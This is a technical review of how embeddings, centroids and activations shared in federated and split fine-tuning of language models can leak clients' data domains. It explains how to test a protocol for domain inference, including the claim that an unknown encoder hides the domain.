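# Privacy leakage from shared embeddings in federated and split fine-tuning of language models

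## What clients send to the server, and who might read it

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. A central server sends the current model to the organisations, called clients. Each client trains the model on local data and returns the changes, which the server averages into a new model for the next round. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a paper on extracting private data across clients, gives the standard example of hospitals that want a joint medical model but cannot combine their datasets because of legal restrictions or business competition.

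With language models, clients seldom start from nothing. They take a model that already writes fluent text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised collection. When the collection consists of instructions paired with good answers, the field speaks of instruction tuning. For $c$ clients with datasets $D_1, \dots, D_c$, the goal is the set of weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

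$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} L(D_i, \theta)$$

Here $L(D_i, \theta)$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ predicts the texts of client $i$.

Sending billions of model weights would be slow, so most projects use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. The client trains only these thin matrices and uploads them as its LoRA update. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold 131,072 in total.

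The privacy argument for these methods is that the raw text stays with the client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes this as a real practical improvement over pooling the data, but notes that the basic design provides no formal privacy guarantee. Someone who knows the previous model and a client's update can sometimes use them to reconstruct a training example.

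Many newer protocols have clients send the server a description of their texts, usually as embeddings, although the formula above doesn't require it. These descriptions show roughly what each client holds, so the server can group similar clients, skip redundant records or pick useful public data to add.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar vectors. The model that turns a text into one embedding is an encoder. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, describe the usual construction. The encoder looks up a vector for each word, runs the sequence through a neural network that adjusts each vector to its context, and reduces the adjusted vectors $h_1, \dots, h_\ell$ to a single one. A common way to do the last step is to average them:

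$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} h_i$$

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, one normally takes the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, giving (3, 4) for a question about insulin doses, (4, 3) for a question about blood sugar, and (4, −3) for a request for a sorting program. All three vectors have length 5. The cosine between the two medical questions' vectors is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. The cosine between the vectors for the insulin question and the programming request is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, so their directions are unrelated.

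A centroid is the average of the embeddings in one cluster of a client's texts. The two medical questions have the centroid (3.5, 3.5), whose cosine with each of them is about 0.99, so it is closer to each question than they are to each other. Its cosine with the programming request is only 0.14. Averaging obscures the wording of the two questions but does not hide that they are medical.

Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text. Their scores are less clear-cut than in this toy case because texts on unrelated subjects still tend to score well above zero.

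### FedDCA: centroids for public text

Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Instruction Tuning of LLMs with Domain Coverage Augmentation*, introduced FedDCA for clients whose own specialised instructions are too few for fine-tuning. The server holds a large public dataset covering several subject areas, such as medicine, finance, code and mathematics. It must choose which public instructions to send each client without seeing the clients' own instructions. The revised method appeared in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025 as *Optimizing Cross-Client Domain Coverage for Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*.

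Each client encodes its instructions, without the answers, and groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies near the average of its cluster. The client then uploads these averages, called centroids. By default, there are 10 clients, each with 100 instructions and 10 centroids. The encoder, a public model called bge-large-en-v1.5, produces 1,024 numbers per text, so each upload contains 10,240 numbers, or about 41 kilobytes at four bytes per number.

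Each cluster contains ten instructions on average, but k-means does not make the clusters equal in size. An instruction unlike all the others may form its own cluster, in which case the centroid the client sends is the exact embedding of one private text. In an earlier form of the algorithm, clients also uploaded the size of each cluster, which would have shown the server which clusters held only one instruction.

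The server now holds 100 centroids and wants to keep ten, one in the slot of each client, that between them represent the domain as broadly as possible. Wang and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call domain coverage:

$$d(D^d, P) = \frac{1}{|D^d|} \sum_{c \in D^d} \max_{p \in P} \mathrm{sim}(p, c)$$

$P$ is the set of chosen centroids, $D^d$ is the set of texts in the domain, and sim is cosine similarity. Coverage is the average, over all texts, of each text's similarity to its most similar chosen centroid. For example, if three texts have best similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, coverage is 0.60. Replacing one centroid with another might lower the second similarity to 0.65 but raise the third to 0.60. The replacement is then worth making because it raises coverage to 0.68.

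There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten centroids from a hundred, so the server searches by swapping. For each slot, it tries each of the other 90 centroids in place of the current one and keeps swaps that raise coverage. In 100 runs per domain, the search usually settled after about one sweep through the clients. Any centroid in the pool can fill any slot, so a hospital's slot may end up holding another hospital's centroid.

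In practice the server does not have $D^d$, so it uses the pool of uploaded centroids instead. Wang and colleagues report that in medicine, coverage is 0.6772 when the server selects with the centroids alone and 0.6782 when it selects with the full domain data. In mathematics the gap is wider, 0.6391 against 0.6699. The medical result matters for privacy because it suggests that a hundred averages can stand in for a whole domain's texts, at least for selection.

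For each slot, the server then compares the chosen centroid with the embeddings of all its public instructions, which it has computed in advance with the same encoder. It discards any instruction whose similarity exceeds 0.7, to avoid near-copies of private data, and sends the client the 1,000 most similar of the rest. Ordinary federated fine-tuning follows, with two of the ten clients exchanging LoRA weights with the server in each of 30 rounds. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the LoRA update has about 13.6 million numbers, over a thousand times as many as the centroids.

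The extra upload improves scores enough to explain why one would accept it. In the 2024 experiments, the average score over six tests was 48.99 when clients trained on their own data, 51.71 when the server retrieved public instructions for each client separately, and 56.56 with FedDCA.

Wang and colleagues point out that a client uploads only averages. Their comparison of methods marks FedDCA as privacy-preserving because it does not share raw local data, but any protocol in which clients send vectors would meet that standard. They recognise that a server that performs retrieval may infer a client's domain, and they propose a variant in which clients do the retrieval. They argue that a server without knowledge of the encoder cannot then interpret what it receives.

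That argument has to hold in a system where someone distributes the encoder. By default, the client and server run the same encoder. A lighter variant, FedDCA*, gives clients an encoder with 22.7 million parameters instead of 335 million, and the server translates the small encoder's vectors into the space of its own larger one. The server learns this translation from public texts embedded by both encoders, so it still has access to the client's encoder, or at least to its output on known texts.

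### FedHDS and other protocols that describe the data

A client can also use centroids to choose which of its own records to train on. *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedHDS for this purpose. The method is meant to reduce the time clients waste on records that duplicate material within the client or held elsewhere.

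In each round, a participating client feeds every local record through the language model and takes the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) from every layer. It joins these vectors end to end and compresses the result to two numbers with t-SNE, which maps points onto a plane while trying to keep nearby points close together. It then clusters the points and sends the centroids to the server. The server clusters the centroids from all participating clients, picks the one nearest the middle of each group, and sends the clients the index numbers of their chosen centroids. For each chosen centroid, the client trains on the single record closest to it.

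Sending the centroids and indices adds very little to the traffic. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues count 44 bytes per client per round for both, compared with 12 megabytes of LoRA weights. At four bytes per number, 44 bytes can hold about five points.

Two numbers carry less information about a text than 1,024 do. t-SNE also computes a new layout for every batch of points, so the same record can land in different places on two clients, or on one client in two rounds. A curious server therefore cannot simply embed a reference text and check which centroid it lands near. Repeated uploads, however, increase what FedHDS exposes. A FedHDS client uploads a new set of centroids each time the server samples it, whereas a FedDCA client uploads centroids only once. With 5 per cent of clients active in each of 40 or 60 rounds, a FedHDS client is sampled two or three times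 on average, and a client in a smaller federation would be sampled more often. Qin and colleagues concede that FedHDS gives the server more information than ordinary federated learning does, and they offer a version with added noise.

*Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes FedRouter, which trains a separate LoRA adapter for each task instead of one for each client. A client embeds its texts with the pretrained base model, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and trains an adapter for each cluster. It uploads all its cluster centroids in the first round, then one centroid and one adapter in each later round. The server clusters the centroids to find which clients share a task, averages the matching adapters, and returns each averaged adapter with a global centroid so that the client knows which of its clusters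 the adapter belongs to. The encoder is the model that all participants are fine-tuning, so it cannot be withheld from any of them.

*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) describes FedCoFiT, a protocol in which clients send text. Each client's model answers a set of public prompts, and the server embeds the answers with its own sentence encoder, clusters them, and selects a representative answer to train on. Clients do not send their private records, but the answers come from a model trained on them. *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes ClientMorpher, a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router directs each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. ClientMorpher groups clients by their routing signatures, the patterns in which their data activate those sub-networks. These signatures contain no embeddings, but they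 are useful for grouping only because they reflect what kind of task each client has.

### Split fine-tuning: a vector for every token

Split fine-tuning is for clients that cannot run and train the whole language model, as the protocols so far require. The client runs the first layers of the model, the server runs the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results throughout training. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps.

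In each training step, the client runs a batch of texts through its own layers, which compute one vector, called an activation, for each token. The client sends these activations to the server, which runs them through the remaining layers to produce the model's predictions. The server then works backwards through its layers to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the loss. It sends the gradients for the activations back to the client, which uses them to adjust its own layers.

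Much of the privacy risk depends on who computes the loss. In the simpler arrangement, a two-part split, the server computes it and so needs the labels, meaning the correct outputs. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so its labels are the training text shifted by one position. A client that sends these labels is therefore sending its text, which the server can read without analysing the activations.

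A three-part split avoids this by leaving the last layers with the client as well. The server sends its output activations back, the client computes the loss privately and returns gradients, and the server finishes the backward pass. Communication doubles because activations and gradients now each cross the network twice. Liu and colleagues regard keeping the loss on the client as essential for language models. It helps to know which of the two arrangements a real system uses before assessing its privacy claims.

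Clients send far more data in split fine-tuning than in FedDCA. For 100 instructions of 200 tokens each, FedDCA sends ten averages in total, while split fine-tuning sends 20,000 activations, in order and without averaging, in a single pass over the data. Most training runs make several passes. Moving the split deeper into the model does not reduce the traffic, because all layers of a standard language model work with vectors of the same length. In some systems, known as split federated learning, each client also uploads the weights of its own layers from time to time so that a server can average them. These uploads resemble ordinary federated updates.

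### Who might read the vectors

How much a centroid reveals may depend on who holds it, so any claim about leakage must specify the attacker.

Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. In FedDCA, such a server has every client's centroids, the LoRA updates, its own public dataset and, by default, the encoder. It can also match each slot to the public records it retrieved for that slot. The assumption is modest because it requires only that someone with access to the server be interested in data already stored there. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this attacker as a person with root access to the machine, whether granted by the operator or gained by breaking in.

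A client may collude with the server. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a paper on adding up client updates securely, defines collusion as the server being able to view the client's internal state and every message the client sends or receives. In a protocol built on embeddings, a single colluding client can pass the encoder to the server, since every client must run the encoder to take part. Even a client with access only to the encoder's output can supply anchor pairs, which are texts known to the attacker together with their vectors in the space under attack. Secrets that every client shares are therefore only as safe as the least trustworthy client. This risk may be acceptable in a consortium of three hospitals, but relying on such secrets seems hard to justify in an open federation with hundreds of members.

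A server that departs from the protocol can make client data easier to recover. In split fine-tuning, the server controls the gradients that go back to the client, and Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which it forges these gradients to gradually push the client's layers towards activations that are easier to decode. FedDCA can be attacked more simply. If the server sets the number of clusters, it can request 100 clusters from a client that holds 100 distinct instructions, and each centroid will then be the embedding of one instruction. A client that knows about this risk can prevent it by enforcing a minimum cluster size.

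Other clients see less than the server does. All of them receive the merged LoRA weights, which is the leakage route that *Simple Yet Effective* examines. Some protocols add other routes. In FedDCA, a client may receive public instructions that the server retrieved using another client's centroid. In FedRouter, a client can sometimes compute another client's centroid exactly. If a global centroid $g$ is the average of two clients' local centroids, $a$ and $b$, the first client knows $a$ and receives $g$, so it can compute $b = 2g - a$. Talasso and colleagues ran their experiments with eight clients in pairs with similar data, which is close to this two-client case. With dozens of clients behind each global centroid, the subtraction would yield only an average of the other clients' centroids.

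Last, an outsider may obtain a stolen copy of what the server stored. What they can do with it depends on its contents. A full server image includes the encoder, the public data and probably the logs that link centroids to clients. A leaked table of vectors might include none of these, so this is the case where the attacker is most plausibly assumed not to know the encoder. An operator can easily reduce the risk from outsiders by deleting the vectors after use. FedDCA needs the centroids only until retrieval is complete, and the server in ordinary federated learning needs individual updates only briefly.

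### What the vectors might give away

Song and Raghunathan divided attacks on embeddings into three classes: recovering the text, inferring a sensitive attribute of it, and determining whether a text was part of a dataset. For federated fine-tuning, it helps to treat the text's domain separately from finer attributes, because their sensitivity can differ greatly.

Domain inference means working out the subject area of a client's data from what the client sends. The subject area is often obvious without this information. Anyone can guess that a hospital has medical texts without seeing its centroid, and in FedDCA's experiments all clients in a run draw their data from one domain, so each client knows the others' domain from its own. The leak matters when the server's operator is outside the group, or when the domain is unexpected, as when a manufacturer's instructions concern insolvency law.

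Finer topics and attributes are more often confidential. A clinic may state on its website that it treats cancer, but it does not publish a sudden cluster of questions about one drug's side effects. An attribute can also be unrelated to the text's subject, such as who wrote it. Song and Raghunathan trained classifiers to recognise the author of a sentence from its embedding, using only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With one family of encoders, they classified hundreds of authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. That figure does not transfer to centroids, which mix several texts, because the attack used encoders from 2020 and embeddings of single sentences. The result does show that an encoder trained to capture meaning can also preserve other information. For split fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues judge that inferring an attribute is typically easier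 than reconstructing the data, and that existing defences are less effective against it.

An attacker who already has a particular text, such as a patient's letter or a leaked contract, may want to link it to an organisation by finding out whether it was in the client's data. Song and Raghunathan tested whether a text had been in the encoder's training data, and their attacks improved on random guessing by about 30 per cent. With FedDCA, the encoder is a public model that has never seen the client's records, and the attacker would want to know whether a text is among those averaged into a centroid. These are different tests, so a low score on one gives no assurance about the other.

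Embedding inversion means reconstructing all or part of a text from its embedding. It is the most damaging outcome and usually the hardest to achieve. An attacker who succeeds generally learns the topic and many attributes as well. Even if nobody can reconstruct a text from a centroid, though, the centroid may still reveal the domain.

Wang and colleagues' privacy experiment on FedDCA tested what an attacker could learn from the fine-tuned model, as a fellow client might, but not what a server could learn from the centroids. They prompted the model 100 times to produce instructions and measured how far the output overlapped with one client's 100 private instructions, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1. On medical data, the score was 0.158 after training on private data alone and between 0.143 and 0.153 with retrieved public instructions added. So the public data did not make the model reproduce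 more of the private data, and may have made it reproduce slightly less.

The table lists the traffic of each protocol. "Each round" means each round in which the client takes part.

| Protocol | Signal | Sender | Receiver | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated fine-tuning with LoRA | LoRA update | Client | Server | Each round |
| Federated fine-tuning with LoRA | Merged LoRA weights | Server | Clients | Each round |
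| FedDCA | 10 centroids of 1,024 numbers | Client | Server | Once, before training |
| FedDCA | 1,000 public instructions | Server | Client | Once, before training |
| FedHDS | Two-dimensional centroids | Client | Server | Each round |
| FedHDS | Indices of the chosen centroids | Server | Client | Each round |
| FedRouter | Local centroids with LoRA adapters | Client | Server | All centroids in the first round, then one with its adapter each round |
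| FedRouter | Global centroid with merged adapter | Server | Client | Each round |
| FedCoFiT | Generated answers | Client | Server | One for each public prompt |
| Split fine-tuning, both forms | One activation per token | Client | Server | Every training step |
| Split fine-tuning, both forms | Gradients for those activations | Server | Client | Every training step |
| Split fine-tuning, two-part only | Labels, equivalent to the text | Client | Server | Every training step |
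| Split fine-tuning, three-part only | Activations from the server's last layer | Server | Client | Every training step |
| Split fine-tuning, three-part only | Gradients for the server's activations | Client | Server | Every training step |
| Split federated learning | Weights of the client's layers | Client | Server | After several local rounds |

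## Testing whether the server can tell a client's domain when it knows the encoder

A FedDCA server has the clients' encoder by default, so it can embed any text and see which centroids are nearby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of domain inference but did not measure how often it would succeed. An organisation can measure this before it joins, using only the encoder and some public texts.

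### The similarity test

1. List the candidate domains, for example medicine, finance, code and mathematics.
2. Choose reference texts for each domain, embed them with the clients' encoder and average them into one reference vector per domain.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of a client's centroids and each reference vector.
4. Let each centroid vote for the domain with the highest similarity. The domain with the most votes is the server's answer for that client, and average similarity breaks ties.
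5. Repeat this for many clients whose true domain the tester knows, and compare the share of correct answers with the guessing rate, which is 25 per cent for four domains.

The test builds on a standard way to classify texts without training a model. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) describes the simplest form, which is to embed the text and the candidate labels, then pick the label with the highest cosine similarity to the text. The test adds a vote for clients that send several vectors.

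A FedDCA server already holds suitable reference texts. The public dataset in the experiments combines 33,955 medical instructions with 76,772 financial, 224,567 mathematical and 52,002 general ones, so whoever assembled it knows which domain each record came from. The server could skip the test and check which collections its retrieved records belong to. It would have to account for the collections' different sizes, because a random draw of 1,000 records from all four would contain about 580 mathematical instructions and 88 medical ones.

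### Domain names, sample texts or a trained classifier

The domain's name is the easiest reference to compute, since a tester can embed a few hundred topic names in seconds and screen a client against all of them. However, a one-word label and a long text are different kinds of input. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) criticises the method on this ground, and adds that the encoder processes each label independently of the text and the other labels. *Zero-Shot Multi-Label Classification of Bangla Documents* (2025) uses two richer references: the label together with keywords, and articles that mention the label.

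For centroids, sample texts are the better choice, because the average embedding of 50 public medical instructions is itself a centroid. The samples should also match the format of the clients' texts, because a set of questions may resemble other questions more than it resembles encyclopaedia articles on the same subject.

A tester who has the encoder can also train a classifier. In the method Song and Raghunathan describe, the tester embeds public texts with known labels, trains a model to predict the label from the embedding, and applies it to the target's embedding. To adapt this to FedDCA, the tester would divide public texts among simulated clients, 100 to each, cluster them as a real client would, and train on the resulting centroids. Unlike cosine similarity, which treats every direction the same, the classifier can learn which directions separate two neighbouring specialties and ignore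 those that all medical texts share.

The similarity test is the natural first attempt because it needs no training. If it identifies the clients' domains, it shows that the server can do so too, but if it fails, the tester should try a classifier before drawing any conclusion.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented for illustration, but they lie within the range of about 0.2 to 0.85 that Wang and colleagues report for cosine similarities in their data. The client is a hospital with ten centroids.

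| Centroid | Medicine | Finance | Code | Mathematics | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 | Medicine |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.44 | Medicine |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 | Medicine |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Medicine |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Medicine |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.51 | Medicine |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.46 | Medicine |
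| 8 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 | Finance |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Mathematics |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.47 | Finance |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Medicine, 7 of 10 |

The server correctly predicts "medicine". The three votes for other domains may also be informative, since a hospital's data might well include questions about billing and dose calculations.

The tester should rank the scores rather than apply a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, only three of the ten centroids would count as medical. *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Zero-Shot Topic Classification* (2026) cites a finding that fixed thresholds perform poorly when the distribution of similarity scores varies across models and label sets.

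Turning the scores into probabilities can mislead as well. The usual formula is the softmax, which for $K$ domains with scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ gives domain $k$ the probability

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}$$

Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives medicine 29 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from a random guess. The percentage is low because the cosine similarities differ by only a few tenths and the formula is sensitive to their scale. The ranking is clear in this example, and the scale does not affect it.

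Now suppose the tester runs ten clients and the server names the right domain for eight of them. A random guess among four domains is right a quarter of the time, so the probability of eight or more correct guesses is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} \, 0.25^k \, 0.75^{10-k} \approx 0.0004$$

Random guessing would produce such a result about 4 times in 10,000. Five correct answers would be inconclusive, because guessing would get five or more right about 8 per cent of the time. The calculation must treat each client as one trial, since ten centroids from one client come from the same dataset and are not independent.

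The clients must also differ in domain. In FedDCA's single-domain runs, a server that always guessed "medicine" would score ten out of ten in the medical run without using the vectors.

### What counts as a secret

When a federation is set up to tune a medical model, an outsider already knows that its clients' domain is medical. A useful test therefore needs classes that an outsider could not infer from the federation's purpose. These might be specialties, such as oncology and cardiology, or tasks, such as summarising discharge letters and answering patients' questions.

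Wang and colleagues describe domains as ambiguous and hierarchical, with medicine containing many sub-tasks, and say this is one reason a server struggles to calculate coverage from public data. It also leaves a tester without a natural list of domains to use as classes. One practical solution is to ask each client what it would not want the server's operator to find out, and to build the classes from the answers.

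Finer classes, such as medical specialties, are harder for the server to tell apart because medical references resemble one another. Random guessing is also less accurate, at 5 per cent for 20 specialties. The leak is the improvement the vectors give over what the server could guess without them, and that baseline may be higher than 5 per cent. If half the clients are general hospitals, a server that always answers "general medicine" is right half the time, and an operator that knows its clients' names can do better still.

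Sometimes the secret is the mixture of topics. *FedDyMem* (2025), a paper on detecting faulty products and abnormal scans in images, turns this into two questions. If $p_{n,g}$ is the share of client $n$'s data that belongs to group $g$, the server tries to infer

$$y_n = \arg\max_g p_{n,g} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_{n,g} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_{n,g} \ge \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

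The first is the client's largest group. The second is whether a given group makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the data, for example whether at least a tenth of a clinic's texts concern one drug.

The votes also give a rough estimate of the whole mixture, which in the table is 70 per cent medicine, 20 per cent finance and 10 per cent mathematics. If the true shares were 80, 15 and 5, this estimate would put 10 per cent of the texts in the wrong domain. Guessing an even split across the four domains would misplace 55 per cent. The estimate is rough because clusters differ in size, but a server that received the cluster sizes, as in the earlier form of FedDCA, could weight the votes by size.

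### Grouping clients without labels

The server can also identify similar clients without a list of domains. In FedDCA, it could reuse the coverage formula to measure how well one client's centroids cover another's, then group pairs with high coverage.

Many protocols openly group clients to train a separate model for each group. *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) treats server-side grouping as an established family of methods. In *Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026), clients upload the text embeddings of their items, and the server pools them and runs k-means. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (2024) describes a language-model method in which the server clusters LoRA adapters by task. *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026) sorts clients into "pseudo-domains" using only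 their model updates.

In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025) tested how accurately a server can group clients by domain, using images. They divided photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches among 18 clients, giving each at least 500 images in a single style. Each pair of clients agreed on a random matrix, kept it secret from the server, and multiplied their embeddings by it before uploading them. The server then computed the earth mover's distance between the two clients' embeddings, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. It grouped clients whose distance fell below a set tolerance.

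The groups matched the four styles perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00 (chance would give 0). The secret matrix did not prevent this because the server needed only the distances between points, which random projections nearly preserve. This server had more information than a FedDCA server, since each client sent dozens of individual embeddings and a reference distance computed from its own data. A perfect score on image styles therefore doesn't guarantee one on text centroids, especially when the groups are neighbouring specialties.

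Zhang and colleagues regard the method as preserving privacy because the server does not know the matrix, but once the server has the groups, it can label a whole group by learning the style of one client in it. Seven of the 18 clients held sketches, so a server that learned this about one of them could infer it for the other six. It could label all 18 by learning the style of four clients, one from each group. The operator may learn a client's style from a press release or a contract, or it can enrol a client of its own with data it knows.

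Group members can also learn about each other using the same subtraction that works in FedRouter. *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026) includes this attack in its threat model.

Grouping clients by their vectors is a useful second check because it can expose a distinction missing from the candidate list. The tester compares the resulting groups with groups the clients would consider sensitive, then repeats the comparison with the client names shuffled to see how closely the two would match by chance.

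### What experiments have found

For their early authorship test, Song and Raghunathan drew sets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 authors from a collection of books, with 250 target sentences per author. A simple linear classifier returned five candidate authors for each target sentence. Five random guesses would include the right author 5 per cent of the time with 100 authors and 0.6 per cent of the time with 800.

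The encoders that leaked most had been trained contrastively to give neighbouring sentences similar embeddings. Neighbouring sentences in a book usually share an author, so this training also gave sentences by the same author similar embeddings. Embeddings from two other kinds of encoder leaked less, but still predicted authorship better than a neural network trained from scratch on the raw sentences. Topic should leak in the same way, and probably more strongly, because neighbouring passages nearly always share a topic.

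*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) still cites papers from 2018 to 2020 to support its account of attribute leakage in text, including one by Pan and colleagues that partially recovered keywords from text embeddings. The 2025 topic results of vec2vec, a method for translating between encoders, are for an attacker who lacks the encoder.

The most direct test of client-domain inference uses images. In *FedDyMem*, five clients hold photographs of carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood in unequal proportions, and the attacker has to name each client's largest group. The experiment generated 20 such federations and used separate ones to train and test the attacker. The attacker was a Deep Sets classifier, a neural network that takes a set of vectors in any order and returns one answer. Guessing would score about 20 per cent in balanced accuracy, which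 is the average of the accuracies for the five groups.

The attacker was 94.7 per cent accurate with unaveraged image features, 66.8 per cent with ordinary model updates, and 54.9 per cent when clients first condensed their features into a smaller set of weighted averages. The attacker also tried to tell whether a group exceeded a given share. It ranked a client that met this condition higher than one that did not 98.5 per cent of the time with unaveraged features and 72 per cent with averages. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

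Averaging therefore reduced the attacker's accuracy a good deal, but it was still nearly three times that of guessing. FedDCA's centroids may well leak more than these averages did, because FedDCA averages only texts that are already similar, which preserves their topic, and its server has the complete encoder. The attacker in *FedDyMem* knew the shared base network but not the layers each client had trained on top of it. That FedDCA leaks more is an inference from how the two systems work, and only a test on text centroids can confirm it.

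Clients that send model outputs face a related risk. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) describes how a server can estimate the mixture of labels in a client's data from the client's predictions on public images. The attack works because a network's predictions remain biased towards the labels most common in its training data. FedCoFiT clients also send outputs for public inputs, so its users have reason to run a similar test.

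Results on embedding inversion are also relevant to whether a server can identify a client's topic. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reconstructed 47.4 per cent of short health-related instructions exactly from the embeddings of one commercial encoder. They caution that their results do not establish how often an attacker could recover a sensitive attribute. That rate could be higher than the rate of exact reconstruction, since a failed reconstruction may still contain the name of a disease.

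### Errors that make a test look reassuring

A test with few clients will often miss a real leak. Suppose an attack identifies the domains of half of all clients on average, when guessing would identify a quarter. With ten clients, a tester might require six correct answers before declaring a leak, since guessing gets six or more only 2 per cent of the time. The attack would get fewer than six in 62 per cent of such tests. With 40 clients and a threshold of 16, guessing reaches the threshold about 3 per cent of the time and the attack about 92 per cent. A federation with only ten members can add simulated clients built from public texts. Each reference vector also needs enough texts, because an average of three or four may reflect peculiarities of those texts rather than the domain.

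A score is easy to misread without its baseline. With 20 equally common specialties, an accuracy of 30 per cent is six times the guessing rate of 5 per cent, even though it may sound harmless. If the server may name five candidates, as in Song and Raghunathan's test, the guessing rate rises to 25 per cent, and the tester must use that as the baseline.

If the domain classes are coarse, the test may show only what everyone already knew. For example, it might classify every client in a medical federation as "medicine". The operator can then truthfully report that the vectors revealed nothing new, even though nobody tested whether they also reveal which hospital treats which disease.

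A weak attack scores low whether or not the information is there. *FedDyMem* shows how to rule out a weak attack by running the same attack on the unaveraged vectors as well. The attack scores 94.7 per cent on those vectors, so the drop to 54.9 per cent can be credited to the averaging. If an attack fails even on single, unprotected embeddings of public texts, it needs improvement before a low score can count as evidence of privacy.

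## Testing the claim that an unknown encoder hides the domain

The similarity test requires the clients' encoder, so withholding it from the server looks like a simple way to prevent domain inference. Wang and colleagues rely on this idea in a variant of FedDCA that moves the search for public instructions to the clients. The server still selects centroids from the uploaded pool, but it sends each client a centroid, which the client uses to find similar instructions on the web. The server no longer embeds any text, so it does not need the encoder.

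### The argument and its two examples

The argument runs as follows:

1. The server does not know which encoder the clients use.
2. Without the encoder, the server cannot tell what an embedding means.
3. The server therefore cannot infer a client's domain from its embeddings.

Wang and colleagues write in one place that inferring the domain becomes "significantly more challenging" and in another that the server "cannot" do it. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but only the stronger one would justify uploading centroids without further protection.

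They support the claim with two examples that use bge-large-en-v1.5 as the client's encoder and bert-large-uncased as the server's. Both produce 1,024 numbers per text. When both encoders embed "hello world", the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.1829.

The other example uses three instructions. The client's encoder embeds a request to create an array of even numbers. The server's encoder embeds a request to write a string-replacement method and a question about the sentiment of a news item on a Finnish utility. The client's embedding has a similarity of 0.1464 to the server's programming instruction and 0.1879 to the finance question, so a server that relied on these scores would put the client in the wrong domain.

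### Why raw scores across encoders settle little

Two separately trained encoders may use their coordinates differently. The toy encoder from earlier gave (3, 4) for a question about insulin, (4, 3) for one about blood sugar and (4, −3) for a request for a sorting program. Suppose a second encoder produces the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (3, 4).

The cosine between the two encoders' vectors for the insulin question is now 0. The cosine between the first encoder's insulin vector and the second encoder's programming vector is 1, even though the texts are unrelated. Within the second encoder's space, however, the two medical questions still have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, and the insulin question still has a cosine of 0 with the programming request. A low or misleading score across encoders therefore shows that the coordinates differ, not that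 the vectors have lost any information about the texts.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make the general point that an embedding carries meaning through its relations to other embeddings rather than its absolute direction. This partly supports FedDCA's argument, because the server can learn almost nothing from a single vector if it doesn't know the encoder. But a FedDCA server receives 100 centroids and can compute all 4,950 pairwise similarities between them without the encoder.

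A single triple of sentences would be weak evidence even if raw scores were the right thing to measure. Scores that carried no information about the domain would put a triple in the wrong order about half the time, and scores that carried a little would still often do so. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.03, so chance could easily produce the gap of 0.04 between the two scores.

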